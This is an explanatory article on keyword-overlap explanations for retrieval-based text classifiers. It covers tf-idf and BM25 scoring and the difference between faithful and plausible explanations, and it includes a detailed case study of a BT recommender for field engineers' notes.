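# Keyword-overlap explanations: justifying a recommended class by the words a text shares with earlier cases

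## What does a keyword-overlap explanation show?

A keyword-overlap explanation is a list of scored words that a system displays as its reason for putting a text into a class. The system finds similar earlier texts that have already been classified, recommends the most common class among them, and lists the words they share with the new text. Some lists have a second column for words the texts do not share. The list is meant for someone who must act on the recommendation and wants to know where it came from.

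Martin, Liret and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainability Methods Intended for Multiple Stakeholders*, describe a system of this kind for a telecoms company. Field engineers there write short notes on their jobs, and office staff read the notes and choose the next action. In one note an engineer reported that the drop wire (the cable that brings a line to a building) was already up at the front of the property. The landlord, however, wanted it on the wall of the flat above the flat roof, and drilling out from where the customer needed the socket would lead onto that roof. The system recommended the action "Out of time", which means re-allocating the engineer, and displayed these words:

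| Shared with the earlier notes | Score | Not shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 3.33 | one | 0.29 |
| roof | 2.76 | insid | 0.29 |
| wire | 1.43 | coil | 0.28 |
| drop | 1.18 | side. | 0.27 |
| abov | 0.7 | build | 0.27 |

Two of the listed words are missing their last letter, and one still has a full stop attached. None of the five words on the right occurs in the engineer's note, so they must come from the earlier notes. Neither column includes "landlord" or "drill", which a human reader might have picked out first. "Flat" occurs three times in the note, once meaning an apartment and twice describing the shape of a roof, but the system treats all three as the same word.

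### How retrieval produces a class

The system recommends a class through classification by retrieval, which starts by turning every text into numbers. The program first removes stop words, such as "the" and "of", which occur in nearly every text and so do little to tell one text from another. It then stems the remaining words, cutting each back to a root so that "drill", "drilled" and "drilling" count as the same word. The root need not be an English word, as "abov" and "insid" show. Martin and colleagues kept the 300 most common words that remained and gave each one a weight in each note. This weight, known as tf-idf, rises with the word's frequency in the note and falls with the number of notes that contain it. The system ignores all other words, even those that may matter to an engineer.

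Stemming helps the program but makes the explanation harder to read. In *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018) produced word lists for Swedish news articles. They left out stemming so that their readers would see whole words, and accepted that this might have slightly affected the predictions.

Next the system compares the new note, called the query text, with each stored note and gives the pair a similarity score. The score is higher the more weight the two notes put on the same words. The stored notes with the highest scores are called the neighbours. The telecoms system had about 5,300 stored notes, each with one of 29 possible actions as its class, and it used the five highest-scoring ones as neighbours.

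The neighbours then vote on the class. In the simplest form of this k-nearest-neighbour voting, where k is the number of neighbours that vote, the most common class wins. Martin and colleagues gave closer neighbours a heavier vote, which can reverse the result. Suppose two of the five neighbours have the class "Out of time", with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and three have "Hoist required", with similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. "Hoist required" wins a plain count, but if each vote is weighted by similarity, "Out of time" wins by 1.7 to 1.0.

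The program chooses the class based on what people decided about earlier notes, not by applying a rule that work above a flat roof takes too long. A natural way to explain the result is therefore to show those notes and what they have in common with the new one.

### Where the idea comes from

Explaining a decision by comparison with past cases is part of case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by looking up similar old ones. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace its development to the United States in the 1980s. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004), in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe a form of explanation in which the system presents similar cases and lets the user consider how they relate to one another. The comparison can be short. In an example from McSherry (2005), *Explanation in Recommender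 Systems*, a program that recommends personal computers explains that case 38 differs from the customer's request only in processor speed and monitor size, and is better than case 50 on memory and price.

The telecoms system builds on this work. Martin had earlier presented a recommender for field engineers that combined case-based reasoning with heuristic techniques. Martin and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Massie, Craw and Wiratunga on visualising case-based reasoning for the point that users need to see how a query differs from its neighbours, which the column of unshared words shows.

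Keyword-overlap explanations also have origins in search engines. In *ExDocS*, Polley, Janki and colleagues (2021) identify the earliest attempts to explain search results as displays of how the search terms are distributed through a document, such as Hearst's TileBars of 1995. Their own search system draws a bar beside each document to show how much each search term contributed to its rank. A more familiar example is the panel that opens from the three dots beside a Google result. In *Learn more*, Tucker (2021) announced that the panel would show some of the factors connecting a result to a search, including matching keywords, related terms, links from other pages and the searcher's location.

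### Shared, similar, decisive

A reader who sees "flat, 3.33" beside a recommendation may take it to mean at least three things: that the word occurs in both the text and earlier cases, that it raised the similarity score, or that it decided the class. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

A keyword-overlap explanation shows that two texts share certain words, which anyone can check by reading them, with some allowance for stemming. Listing the shared words requires no model, and a program could do it for any two texts picked at random. Google's panel makes the same kind of limited statement. According to Google's help page, it reads "These search terms appear in this result". The same page makes the much larger claim that search terms are one of the most important factors in finding results. It also warns that a highly relevant result may lack the exact terms, as when a search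 for jogging shoes brings up a page about running shoes. The panel can therefore be correct about the words on the page and still leave out why the page came up.

Whether a shared word raised the similarity score depends on how the system represents texts. In the telecoms system, a shared "flat" can add a good deal to the score, but "the", which occurs in almost any two notes, adds nothing because the program deleted it before comparing them. The word scores concern this contribution to similarity, since Martin and colleagues describe them as a measure of how each term's similarity influenced the selection of a neighbour.

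A word can contribute a lot to similarity without deciding the class. In the invented vote above, if all five neighbours contain "wire", removing that word lowers all five similarities, and "Out of time" still wins provided they fall by similar amounts. But if only the two "Out of time" notes contain "flat", and removing it lowers their similarities to 0.5 and 0.4 while the rest stay about the same, the tally becomes 0.9 to 1.0 and the recommendation changes. Both words raised the similarity of the winning notes, but only "flat" affected the outcome. Words can also be redundant. If "flat" and "roof" always occur together, removing either one may not change the recommendation, though removing both would.

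A single column of word scores can't show the difference between raising a case's similarity and settling the recommendation. Top Case, the holiday recommender in McSherry's 2005 paper, makes this distinction when it explains its questions. It asks for one preference at a time and gives a reason for each question. If the answer could only bring a holiday closer to the customer's wishes, the explanation shows how much that holiday's similarity would increase, from one value to another, and how many rivals the answer would eliminate, if any. The program uses the word "confirm" only for an answer that would settle the recommendation whatever else the customer might specify.

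A shared feature can even count against the recommended class. McSherry (2004), in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR* (case-based reasoning), objected that explanations which only show a past case can mislead, because they don't separate the features that support the outcome from those that oppose it. One of his examples is a program that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. In an adapted version of this example, the program retrieves a past driver who was over the limit and who, like the present driver, had eaten a large meal. Food slows the absorption of alcohol, so the meal is a reason to expect a lower reading, but a list of what the two drivers share would present it as support for "over the limit".

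It matters whether the scores relate to the class or to the choice of neighbours, and a reader can't tell which by looking at them. Löfström and colleagues removed each word from an article in turn and recorded how the predicted probability of each class changed, so their scores relate directly to the class. The telecoms scores relate to the choice of neighbours. When Martin and colleagues consulted the future users of their system, those users wanted to know what had led it to recommend one scenario. Above all, they wanted counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the answer to change. They were asking for the decisive words, but they got a list of shared words with similarity scores, which may well include the decisive ones but doesn't mark them.

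### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on faithfulness or on whether the prediction is right.

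An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. It will produce sensible reasons, but nothing ties them to how the classifier actually works. McSherry's 2005 paper describes a test by Herlocker and colleagues of explanations for film recommendations. The second most convincing explanation was just a statement that the system had predicted correctly for the user 80% of the time. That may be an excellent reason to trust a recommendation, but it doesn't explain why the system picked a particular film.

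The telecoms example shows how a reader can help convince himself that an explanation is sound. An engineer who reviewed the list commented that "Roof is rightly highlighted" and thought the explanation fair, because the job involved the extra step of drilling out. But "drill" is not on the list, and none of the listed words relates to time. The engineer supplied the link from his knowledge of such jobs. His comment is good evidence that the list was plausible to someone who knows the work, but he could not tell whether "roof" affected the vote.

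A faithful list can also look implausible. "Abov" looks like a silly reason to re-allocate an engineer, but if the program used it in its calculation, a faithful list has to include it. A designer who removed it to please readers would make the list more plausible but less faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the model's prediction.

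If people make better decisions with an explanation, that shows the explanation is useful, but not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing of how the system arrived at its answers.

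They go further and argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems right for a person who sees only what is on the screen. It is less obviously right for a model that counts words, because anyone with access to the weights could redo the sum. Martin and colleagues chose such a model partly because its numbers correspond to words that a reader can see in the notes. Polley and colleagues made a similar choice, re-ranking search results by simple counts of the search terms so that they could explain the ranking. Mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, fell from 0.186 to 0.107.

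A simple model makes a faithful list possible, but the designer still has to derive the list from it correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That question suits a list of five words drawn from a vocabulary of 300, which is bound to leave something out. How to measure the degree of faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks or models.

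## How are the words found and scored?

A word-counting model turns each text into a row of weights, one for every word in the model's vocabulary, and compares two texts by multiplying their rows word by word. A word missing from a text has a weight of zero there, so its product is also zero. The overlapping words are those with a product above zero, and each word's product is its score, so comparing the texts already finds and scores these words.

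Two words count as shared only if they are spelled the same after stemming. If an engineer types "ploe" for "pole", the word won't match any note about poles. *Feature extraction*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of "words" and the typing error "wprds", which a word-counting model treats as unrelated. Splitting both into pairs of letters recovers part of the match (4 of 8 distinct pairs, counting the space at either end), but the explanation would then be a list of letter pairs. The method also ignores word order. In an example from *Dot products*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on search, "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" have identical rows of weights.

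### Weighting a word

The usual weight of a word *t* in a text *d* is

$$\text{tf-idf}_{t,d} = \text{tf}_{t,d} \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}$$

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of those texts that contain the word. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, or idf. It is zero for a word that occurs in every text, and it grows as the word gets rarer.

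The formula counts the texts that contain a word, not its total occurrences, because two equally common words can appear in different numbers of texts. *Inverse document frequency*, from the same textbook, compares "try" and "insurance" in a collection of 806,791 Reuters articles. Each occurs about 10,400 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 articles and "insurance" in only 3,997. A match on "insurance" therefore narrows the search more, and its idf is about 17% higher.

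There is some evidence that rarity matters for engineers' notes in particular. In *Developing a Catalogue of Explainability Methods to Support Expert and Non-Expert Users* (2019), an earlier paper on the telecoms system, Martin, Liret and colleagues also tried a simple rule that matched words without weighting them. It classified the notes less well than tf-idf did, and they took this as a sign that the idf part helped.

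The formula doesn't use the classes. Both *N* and df count notes regardless of which action was chosen for them, so a rare word can get a high weight even if it has nothing to do with the choice between two actions.

### A similarity that splits into words

Cosine similarity multiplies the two texts' weights for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two rows:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \sum_{t} \frac{q_t \, d_t}{|q|\,|d|} \qquad\text{with}\qquad |q| = \sqrt{\sum_t q_t^2}$$

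Here *q* is the query text, *d* is an earlier text, and *q*ₜ and *d*ₜ are their weights for the word *t*. "Length" means the length of the row treated as a vector (an arrow with one coordinate per word), so it depends on the words' weights as well as their number. Dividing by it stops a text from scoring highly just because it has many words.

The two lengths are the same for every word in the sum, so each word's term is its share of the similarity, and the shares add up to the whole.

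In an invented collection of 1,000 notes, no word occurs more than once per note, so each word's weight is ln(1,000 / count), where count is the number of notes containing the word. The query text contains "pole", "tree", "cable" and "customer". Neighbour A has the class "hoist required" and contains "pole", "tree" and "customer". Neighbour B has the class "dig required" and contains "pole", "cable", "customer" and "dig".

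| Word | Notes containing it | Weight | Share of similarity to A | Share of similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 20 | 3.91 | 0.59 | 0 |
| pole | 50 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| dig | 100 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| cable | 200 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.12 |
| customer | 500 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The vector lengths are 5.23 for the query, 4.98 for A and 4.16 for B. The share of "pole" in the similarity to A is its weight squared, 8.97, divided by 5.23 × 4.98, which gives 0.34. The weight is squared because it enters once from each text. Squaring exaggerates the differences between words, so "tree" has about 32 times the share of "customer" although it weighs less than six times as much.

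These shares are exact for this version of tf-idf, but other versions give different shares that are equally exact. By default, scikit-learn computes idf as ln((1 + *N*)/(1 + df)) + 1, so even a word found in every text has an idf of 1. With that formula, the similarities in the example become 0.93 and 0.60. The share of "customer" in the match with A rises from 0.02 to 0.06, while that of "tree" falls from 0.59 to 0.52. If a designer calculates the displayed scores with the textbook formula while the model uses the library's, the scores will be slightly wrong.

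*Tf-idf weighting* (2008) describes a simpler score, the "overlap score measure", which skips the division and adds up the tf-idf weights, in the stored text, of the words that also occur in the query. On this measure A scores 7.60 and B scores 5.30, and "pole" counts for 3.00 in both. These scores depend on the base of the logarithm. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10 would cut them all by more than half without changing the ranking, but the cosine shares would stay the same because the change cancels out. A cosine share also can't exceed 1, so the 3.33 beside "flat" in the telecoms list must be on some other scale.

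### Why "pole" adds more to the losing class

A is the nearer neighbour, so a system that uses only the nearest note recommends a hoist. A reader who sees "pole, 0.34" on the list will probably take the word as a reason for the hoist. But "pole" adds 0.41 to the similarity with B, whose class the system did not recommend.

The weight of "pole" is 3.00 in both notes, so the difference comes entirely from the lengths of their vectors. A contains "tree", the rarest word in the example, which makes its vector longer and shrinks the share of every other word in it. A word's score therefore depends partly on what else the neighbour contains, but not on how many pole jobs needed a hoist and how many needed digging.

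Showing the runner-up would help. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, distinguish a pointwise explanation, which accounts for the score of one document, from a pairwise one, which accounts for why one document ranks above another. The usual keyword list is pointwise. With cosine shares the pairwise version needs only a subtraction, A's share minus B's:

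- tree: +0.59
- pole: −0.07
- cable: −0.12
- customer: 0.00 (slightly below zero)

The total is +0.40, the difference between the two similarities. Only "tree" counts toward the hoist. This is closer to the counterfactual explanations that the telecoms users asked for.

Even in the subtracted list, the −0.07 beside "pole" is again only the length effect, not mild evidence for digging. These numbers also can't be used to predict what would happen if a word were missing from the query, because removing a word changes the lengths as well as the sum.

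### Words that only one text contains

"Dig" occurs in B but not in the query, so it adds nothing to the sum. It does lengthen B's vector from 3.47 to 4.16, which lowers the similarity between B and the query from 0.66 to 0.55.

An unshared word that accounts for a fraction *s* of a vector's squared length multiplies the similarity by √(1 − *s*). "Dig" accounts for 31% of the squared length of B's vector, so it multiplies the similarity by 0.83. A rare unshared word therefore lowers a neighbour's similarity more than a common one does.

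A designer who wants to print a number beside "dig" could use its weight, 2.30, or the amount by which it lowers the similarity, 0.11. The second looks comparable with the scores of the shared words, which always sum to the similarity, but the reductions from unshared words don't add up in the same way. Suppose B also contained "traffic", another unshared word found in 100 notes. The similarity would drop further, to 0.48. Removing either word alone would then raise it by 0.07, but removing both would raise it by 0.18. The reduction assigned to each word depends on the order in which the words are removed, so printing these reductions and the shared words' scores in matching columns would wrongly suggest that they are on the same scale.

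The second column can also mix words with different effects. A word that occurs in the query but in none of the stored notes being compared lengthens only the query's vector. Every similarity is divided by that length, so they all fall in the same proportion and keep their order. An unshared word in a neighbour lowers only that neighbour's similarity and can lower its rank. "Cable" falls between these cases because the query shares it with B, where it adds 0.12, but not with A.

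Designers also choose how heavily an unshared word counts. FreeDiscovery's *Feature extraction*, a manual page for an open-source text-analysis package, lists a variant called pivoted normalisation, which replaces the plain length with an adjusted one to avoid penalising long documents too much. With that setting, the same "dig" could lower B's score by less.

For a planner, a missing word may be the best reason for a recommendation. An engineer who needed digging would presumably have mentioned it, so the absence of "dig" from the note is evidence against a class that involves digging. Cosine similarity partly captures this through vector length, but it treats all unshared words of the same rarity identically, so it can't distinguish an informative absence from an irrelevant one.

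### Several neighbours, one class

Relying on one neighbour is risky, since somebody may have put that note in the wrong class. *k nearest neighbor*, from the same textbook, gives 3 and 5 as common numbers of neighbours, though some systems use 50 to 100. When the neighbours' votes are their cosine similarities, the score of a class *c* is

$$\text{score}(c,q) = \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{neighbours in } c} \text{sim}(q,d)$$

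According to the textbook, this weighting is often more accurate than a plain count of votes. The class score can also still be divided among the words. It is a sum of similarities, and each similarity is a sum of word shares, so a word's score for the class is the sum of its shares across the neighbours in that class.

Now suppose the example has another neighbour, C, with the class "dig required" and the words "pole", "cable" and "dig". Its similarity to the query is 0.54, of which "pole" contributes 0.42 and "cable" 0.12. The total for "dig required" rises to 0.55 + 0.54 = 1.09, against 0.95 for "hoist required", so the recommendation changes to "dig required". Summed over B and C, the word scores for this class are "pole" 0.83, "cable" 0.24 and "customer" 0.02. "Pole" scores highest because it has the largest weight of the words the query shares with B or C, but it also appears in A,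 whose class lost.

A system can also average the scores instead of summing them. In the telecoms system, Martin and colleagues combined the word scores of a class's neighbours with a distance-weighted average, and based the confidence for each class on its nearest neighbour alone. An average removes the effect of how many neighbours each class has, which may have decided the vote. In the example, the plain averages for "dig required" are "pole" 0.41, "cable" 0.12 and "customer" 0.01. They total 0.55, against 0.95 for the losing class. The confidence figures would also be 0.55 and 0.95. These numbers are correct, but a reader would conclude that the system had picked the weaker option.

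Whether the word shares add up to the vote also depends on how distance enters it. Suppose each neighbour's vote is one divided by its distance from the query, where distance is the straight line between vectors scaled to length 1. That distance equals √(2 − 2 × similarity), so the votes are 3.21 for A, 1.06 for B and 1.04 for C, and "Hoist required" wins by 3.21 to 2.10. The texts, weights, neighbours and shared words are the same as before. But the reciprocal of a square root doesn't split into one term per word, so the shares still describe each similarity exactly but no longer add up to the vote. Martin and colleagues describe the votes in their system as weighted by distance, so the exact split may hold there for the similarities but not for the final tally.

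The word "shared" is also imprecise when there are several neighbours. Martin and colleagues count a term as overlapping if it appears in the query and in at least one neighbour with a given label. "Customer" counts as an overlapping word for "dig required" even though C doesn't contain it, and with 50 neighbours a listed word could come from a single note.

### BM25 and search engines' own breakdowns

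Many search engines rank documents with BM25, a formula that keeps the idf but changes the other part of the weight. In the version that the search engine OpenSearch uses, the score is

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \frac{\text{tf}_{t,d}}{K_d + \text{tf}_{t,d}} \times \text{idf}_t \qquad\text{where}\qquad K_d = k_1\left[(1 - b) + b\,L_d / L_{\text{avg}}\right]$$

with idf = ln(1 + (*N* − df + 0.5)/(df + 0.5)). *L*ₔ is the number of words in the document, *L*ₐᵥ₉ is the average for the collection, and *k*₁ and *b* are settings, usually about 1.2 and 0.75.

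The setting *k*₁ controls saturation, the effect by which each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, one occurrence gives the fraction a value of 0.45 and three give 0.71, and the value stays below 1 however often the word occurs. Writing "flat" three times therefore counts for 1.6 times as much as writing it once. Under plain tf-idf it would count for three times as much, and if both notes repeated the word three times, its product in the cosine sum would be nine times as large before the division by length. *Okapi BM25* (named after the Okapi system, which first used the formula) explains that only the presence of a word matters when *k*₁ is 0, and that a large *k*₁ gives almost the same effect as using raw counts.

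The setting *b* controls the correction for length, from none at 0 to full correction at 1. With the usual settings, a single occurrence gives 0.32 in a document twice the average length, compared with 0.45 in one of average length. BM25 measures length by counting words, whereas cosine similarity also takes their weights into account. In BM25, an unshared "dig" and an unshared "customer" therefore lower a document's score by the same amount.

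That is enough to reverse the result for "pole". If the average note has four words, BM25 gives A a score of 3.83 and B a score of 2.40, with "pole" contributing 1.51 to A's score and 1.36 to B's. It contributes more to A because BM25 penalises B for having more words. Under cosine similarity, it contributed more to B because A's rarer words gave A the longer vector. Both formulas rank A first and would produce the same list of shared words, but they differ on which neighbour "pole" favours.

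BM25 is also a sum with one term per query word, and some search engines will print the sum. OpenSearch's *Explain API* documents a command that returns the calculation behind a document's score. In its example, a search for "computer" finds a product whose name contains the word once, and the score of 0.315 breaks down as follows:

1. The idf is 0.693, because 2 of the 4 products contain the word.
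2. The fraction for frequency and length is 0.455, because the word occurs once and the name has two words, which is also the average.
3. The product of the two is 0.315.

The output lists all the inputs, including *k*₁ and *b*, so a reader can check every step. For a query of several words, the total score is the sum of the scores for each word. Elastic shows an older version of this output from Elasticsearch, a search engine that, like OpenSearch, is built on the Lucene software library. Its top line is "sum of:", with the word's entry beneath it. Unshared words in the document have no entry and count only through the document's length, which avoids the difficulty of scoring each one separately.

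The size of a score in these breakdowns means little by itself. In an example from Elastic's *Explain API*, a single matching word scores 1.694, the product of an idf of 1.386, a fraction of 0.556 and a "boost" of 2.2. The boost is *k*₁ + 1, a factor that some versions of BM25 include and the OpenSearch example leaves out. It multiplies every word's score equally, so it can't change a ranking, but it makes the same match score more than twice as high in one engine as in the other.

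Saha and colleagues report that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable, and the printed sums support this for the score itself. However, OpenSearch presents its command as a debugging tool and recommends using it sparingly because it takes a lot of computing. OpenSearch also warns that the values may be slightly off, because the engine stores a collection in pieces called shards, and a single shard's statistics can differ from those of the whole collection.

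### Weights learned from the classes

A linear classifier also adds up one number per word, but its numbers come from the classes. During training it learns a weight for every word, and it puts a text in a class if the sum of the weights of the words present exceeds a threshold. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* gives an example for Reuters articles about interest rates, with a threshold of 0. For the text "rate discount dlrs world" ("dlrs" is newswire shorthand for dollars) the sum is

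0.67 + 0.46 − 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.07

so the text goes into the class, though only just. "Dlrs" and "world" have negative weights because they are typical of articles about currency, the competing class. A list that showed only "rate, 0.67" and "discount, 0.46" would make a narrow decision look like a comfortable one.

Overlap scores can't be negative, since they are products of weights that are never below zero. A word that is evidence against the recommended class can therefore only appear with a positive score or not at all. The signs of a linear classifier's weights separate pros from cons. McSherry found this separation missing from explanations by similar case.

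The contrast is clearest in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is linear in this sense. It weights each word by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability in texts of the class to its probability in the other texts. If "pole" made up the same proportion of the words in hoist notes and dig notes, its weight in a choice between the two would be ln 1, or zero, whereas its cosine shares were 0.34 and 0.41. If "tree" were five times as frequent in hoist notes as in dig notes, its weight would be ln 5, or 1.61, in every note.

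A nearest-neighbour system has no fixed weight of this kind to display. The textbook classes it as nonlinear, because the shape of the boundary between two classes depends on the positions of the stored texts, and no single set of word weights describes it. The word "pole" may change the result of the vote for one note but not for another, depending on each note's nearest neighbours.

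## What happened when telecoms engineers and office staff used one?

British Telecommunications (BT) and Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen collaborated on the system that recommended "Out of time" for the job above the flat roof. The engineers who write the notes and the office staff who act on them tried a prototype on BT's intranet.

The office staff are planning agents. BT breaks a complicated order, such as a fibre installation, into a chain of tasks, and when an engineer leaves a task unfinished, an agent has to decide what the job needs next, which may be a hoist, a dig or traffic management. The agent relies mainly on the engineer's note but lacks the engineer's training. Martin and colleagues report that agents work less efficiently and make more mistakes when the notes are complicated.

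In *Explainability through Transparency and User Control*, Martin, Liret and colleagues mention an earlier program that suggested tasks to engineers. The engineers resented not knowing the reasons for its suggestions, so they were unlikely to welcome a new system that gave none. Staff also hoped that seeing which words in a note went with which action would help agents get better at reading the notes themselves.

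### A test score of 99.1%

The developers collected 46 days of notes, about 6,800 in all, spread over 33 possible actions. They dropped the actions with fewer than five notes, along with one large class called "No New Action Required". That left 5,343 notes and 29 actions. The classes are very uneven. "Out of time" has 1,120 notes, "Dig required" has 614, and the rarest has 7.

They tested with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the notes into five parts and classifying each part using the other four. They tried three classifiers and two ways of turning notes into numbers, tf-idf and Doc2Vec. The tf-idf version was limited to the 300 most common stems. Doc2Vec, in the version they used, averages the numbers a small neural network has learned for each word, so no number in the result corresponds to a particular word in the note.

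| Notes represented by | Classifier | Accuracy with "No New Action Required" | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 5 nearest neighbours | 50.88% | 99.10% |
| tf-idf | logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 54.60% | 76.08% |
| tf-idf | neural network | 54.30% | 98.25% |
| Doc2Vec | 5 nearest neighbours | 27.70% | 16.24% |
| Doc2Vec | logistic regression | 22.80% | 23.64% |
| Doc2Vec | neural network | 28.10% | 28.06% |

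Without the large class, tf-idf with nearest neighbours was the most accurate method, so Martin and colleagues did not have to sacrifice accuracy to get a model they could explain. Doc2Vec did badly throughout. With nearest neighbours it was right for 16.24% of the 5,343 notes, while always answering "Out of time" would be right for 21%. Martin and colleagues attributed this to the small number of notes and to a technical vocabulary that ruled out using a model trained on other texts.

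The 99.10% figure depends heavily on leaving out the class "No New Action Required". Agents use this class when somebody has already arranged the next step, which they can't tell from the note. Martin and colleagues explain that notes in this class use a mixture of the technical vocabulary, so their words don't identify the class. After feedback from users, the developers left it out until they could get the missing information from another source.

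That is a good reason to remove the class, but leaving its notes out of the count cannot by itself explain the gap. Even if the system had got every note in the class wrong, its correct answers, about 3,460 of them, would have covered only 65% of the other 5,343 notes. With the class removed, it got 99% of those same notes right. So at least about 1,800 notes went from wrong to right, although the notes themselves had not changed.

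Removing the class took its notes out of the pool of neighbours that could vote, which would help if they had been outvoting the right neighbours. But the class held only about a fifth of all the notes, and for this to explain the improvement, it would have to have spoiled the result for a third of the rest.

In his doctoral thesis, *Similarity and Explanation for Dynamic Telecommunication Engineer Support*, Martin (2021) reports a further test on the notes without that class. Accuracy was highest with a single neighbour and fell as more neighbours voted, to 57.1% with 21. Martin attributes this to each note having only a few close matches, because quite specific wording leads to each action but engineers express it in many ways.

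Copied text would produce the same pattern. Engineers write a new note each time they fail to finish a task, so one job can have several notes, and an engineer may well reuse the same wording. If one of two near-identical notes is in the test set and the other is among the stored notes, the program only has to find the match. This could also explain why one class reduced accuracy so much. If an engineer repeats the first note after an agent has already arranged the action, the second note belongs under "No New Action Required", so matching either note to the other gives the wrong class. Neither the papers nor the thesis describes a check for copied notes, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the system would do much worse on a new job than 99.1% suggests.

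### Five words and two sentences

In the list for the flat-roof note, "flat" scored highest of the shared words at 3.33, followed by "roof", "wire", "drop" and then "abov" at 0.7. The unshared words all scored between 0.27 and 0.29.

It is not clear what these numbers measure, because neither paper gives a formula. Martin and colleagues describe the scores as measuring the "activation of terms" and combine them in the distance-weighted average mentioned earlier. Martin repeats this description in his thesis, also without a formula. The top four scores are above 1, so they can't be plain cosine shares or averages of them. They could exceed 1 if the program gave closer cases more weight and added up the weighted shares without dividing by the total weight, but that would be a sum rather than the average described.

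Repetition may also raise a word's score. "Flat" appears three times in the engineer's note, "roof", "wire" and "drop" twice each, and "above" once, which fits the order of the scores. The second column is harder to explain. An unshared word adds nothing to the cosine sum, so the 0.28 beside "coil" must come from another calculation. An engineer who saw 3.33 beside one word and 0.29 beside another could not know whether the two numbers were comparable.

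The developers expected that a bare list of words might not mean much to people without engineering experience, so they added a step that turns each list into a sentence:

1. The program splits all the notes in the collection into sentences and gives each one a row of tf-idf weights.
2. It treats the list of shared words as a very short text and gives that a row of weights too.
3. It finds the stored sentence most similar to the list and displays it as a summary of the similarities.
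4. It does the same with the unshared words to get a summary of the differences.

In an example from the 2019 paper by Martin and colleagues, a tree has hit a pole, the pole is leaning, and two spans of overhead cable need replacing. In one neighbouring case, a fallen tree has brought down a cable. The shared words include "pole", "tree", "cable" and "battery", and their best match among the stored sentences is "Pole has been hit by tree", with a similarity of 0.98. "Battery contact was detected" is second, at 0.55. The unshared words, which include "disconnection" and "pair", retrieve "Pair disconnected at pole".

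The program reuses existing sentences, so every summary is in an engineer's own words. Martin and colleagues thought this would reassure engineers and expose agents to the engineers' language a little at a time. But they also saw that, while a program can check that a sentence resembles the list of words, it takes a person to judge whether the sentence is a meaningful summary.

For the flat-roof note, the sentence for the similarities was "Drop wire is already up at front of property", which is almost exactly how the engineer's own note begins. It contains "drop" and "wire" but neither "flat" nor "roof", the two words with the highest scores. The engineer who reviewed the output said "roof" was the right word to highlight, but an agent who read only the sentence would not see it. The sentence for the differences was "I have fitted the socket inside and left a coil of cable". None of that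 happened on this job, but an agent in a hurry could think it had.

The sentences are also less closely connected to the vote than the words are, because the program searches the sentences of every note in the collection, not just those of the five neighbours. The sentence on the screen may therefore come from a note that had no part in the recommendation.

### The two trials

The engineers used the system in a closed test, with time to discuss what they saw while a researcher wrote down their comments. They rated whether the explanation was useful in each of 23 interactions and commented on 17 of them. Fifteen of the 23 ratings were positive. The planning agents used the system during their normal working day. For each of 30 interactions, they rated whether the explanation had supported their work and added a short comment. They rated it as supporting or improving their work in 20 of the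 30.

Both results come to about two thirds, but both samples are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 81% for the engineers and from about 49% to 81% for the agents. These intervals assume the interactions were independent. Martin and colleagues count interactions but sometimes refer to them as engineers, so it is hard to tell how many people took part. If a few people supplied most of the ratings, the uncertainty is greater.

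The engineers may also have been rating the recommendation more than the explanation. Seven of the eight negative ratings were for explanations of wrong actions. Martin's thesis mentions one positive rating for a wrong action, from an engineer who found the explanation "somewhat useful" although it lacked keywords from the text. If that was the only one, engineers approved of 14 out of 15 explanations for right actions and 1 out of 8 for wrong ones.

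Martin and colleagues conclude that users who discover an error in the recommendation are likely to find fault with the explanation too. But the explanation may also be worse in these cases. When the program retrieves the wrong neighbours, the words they share with the note will often be poor reasons for any recommendation, and an engineer who objects to them is right. The trial can't separate these two readings, but on either one, the 65% approval rate partly measures how often the system was correct.

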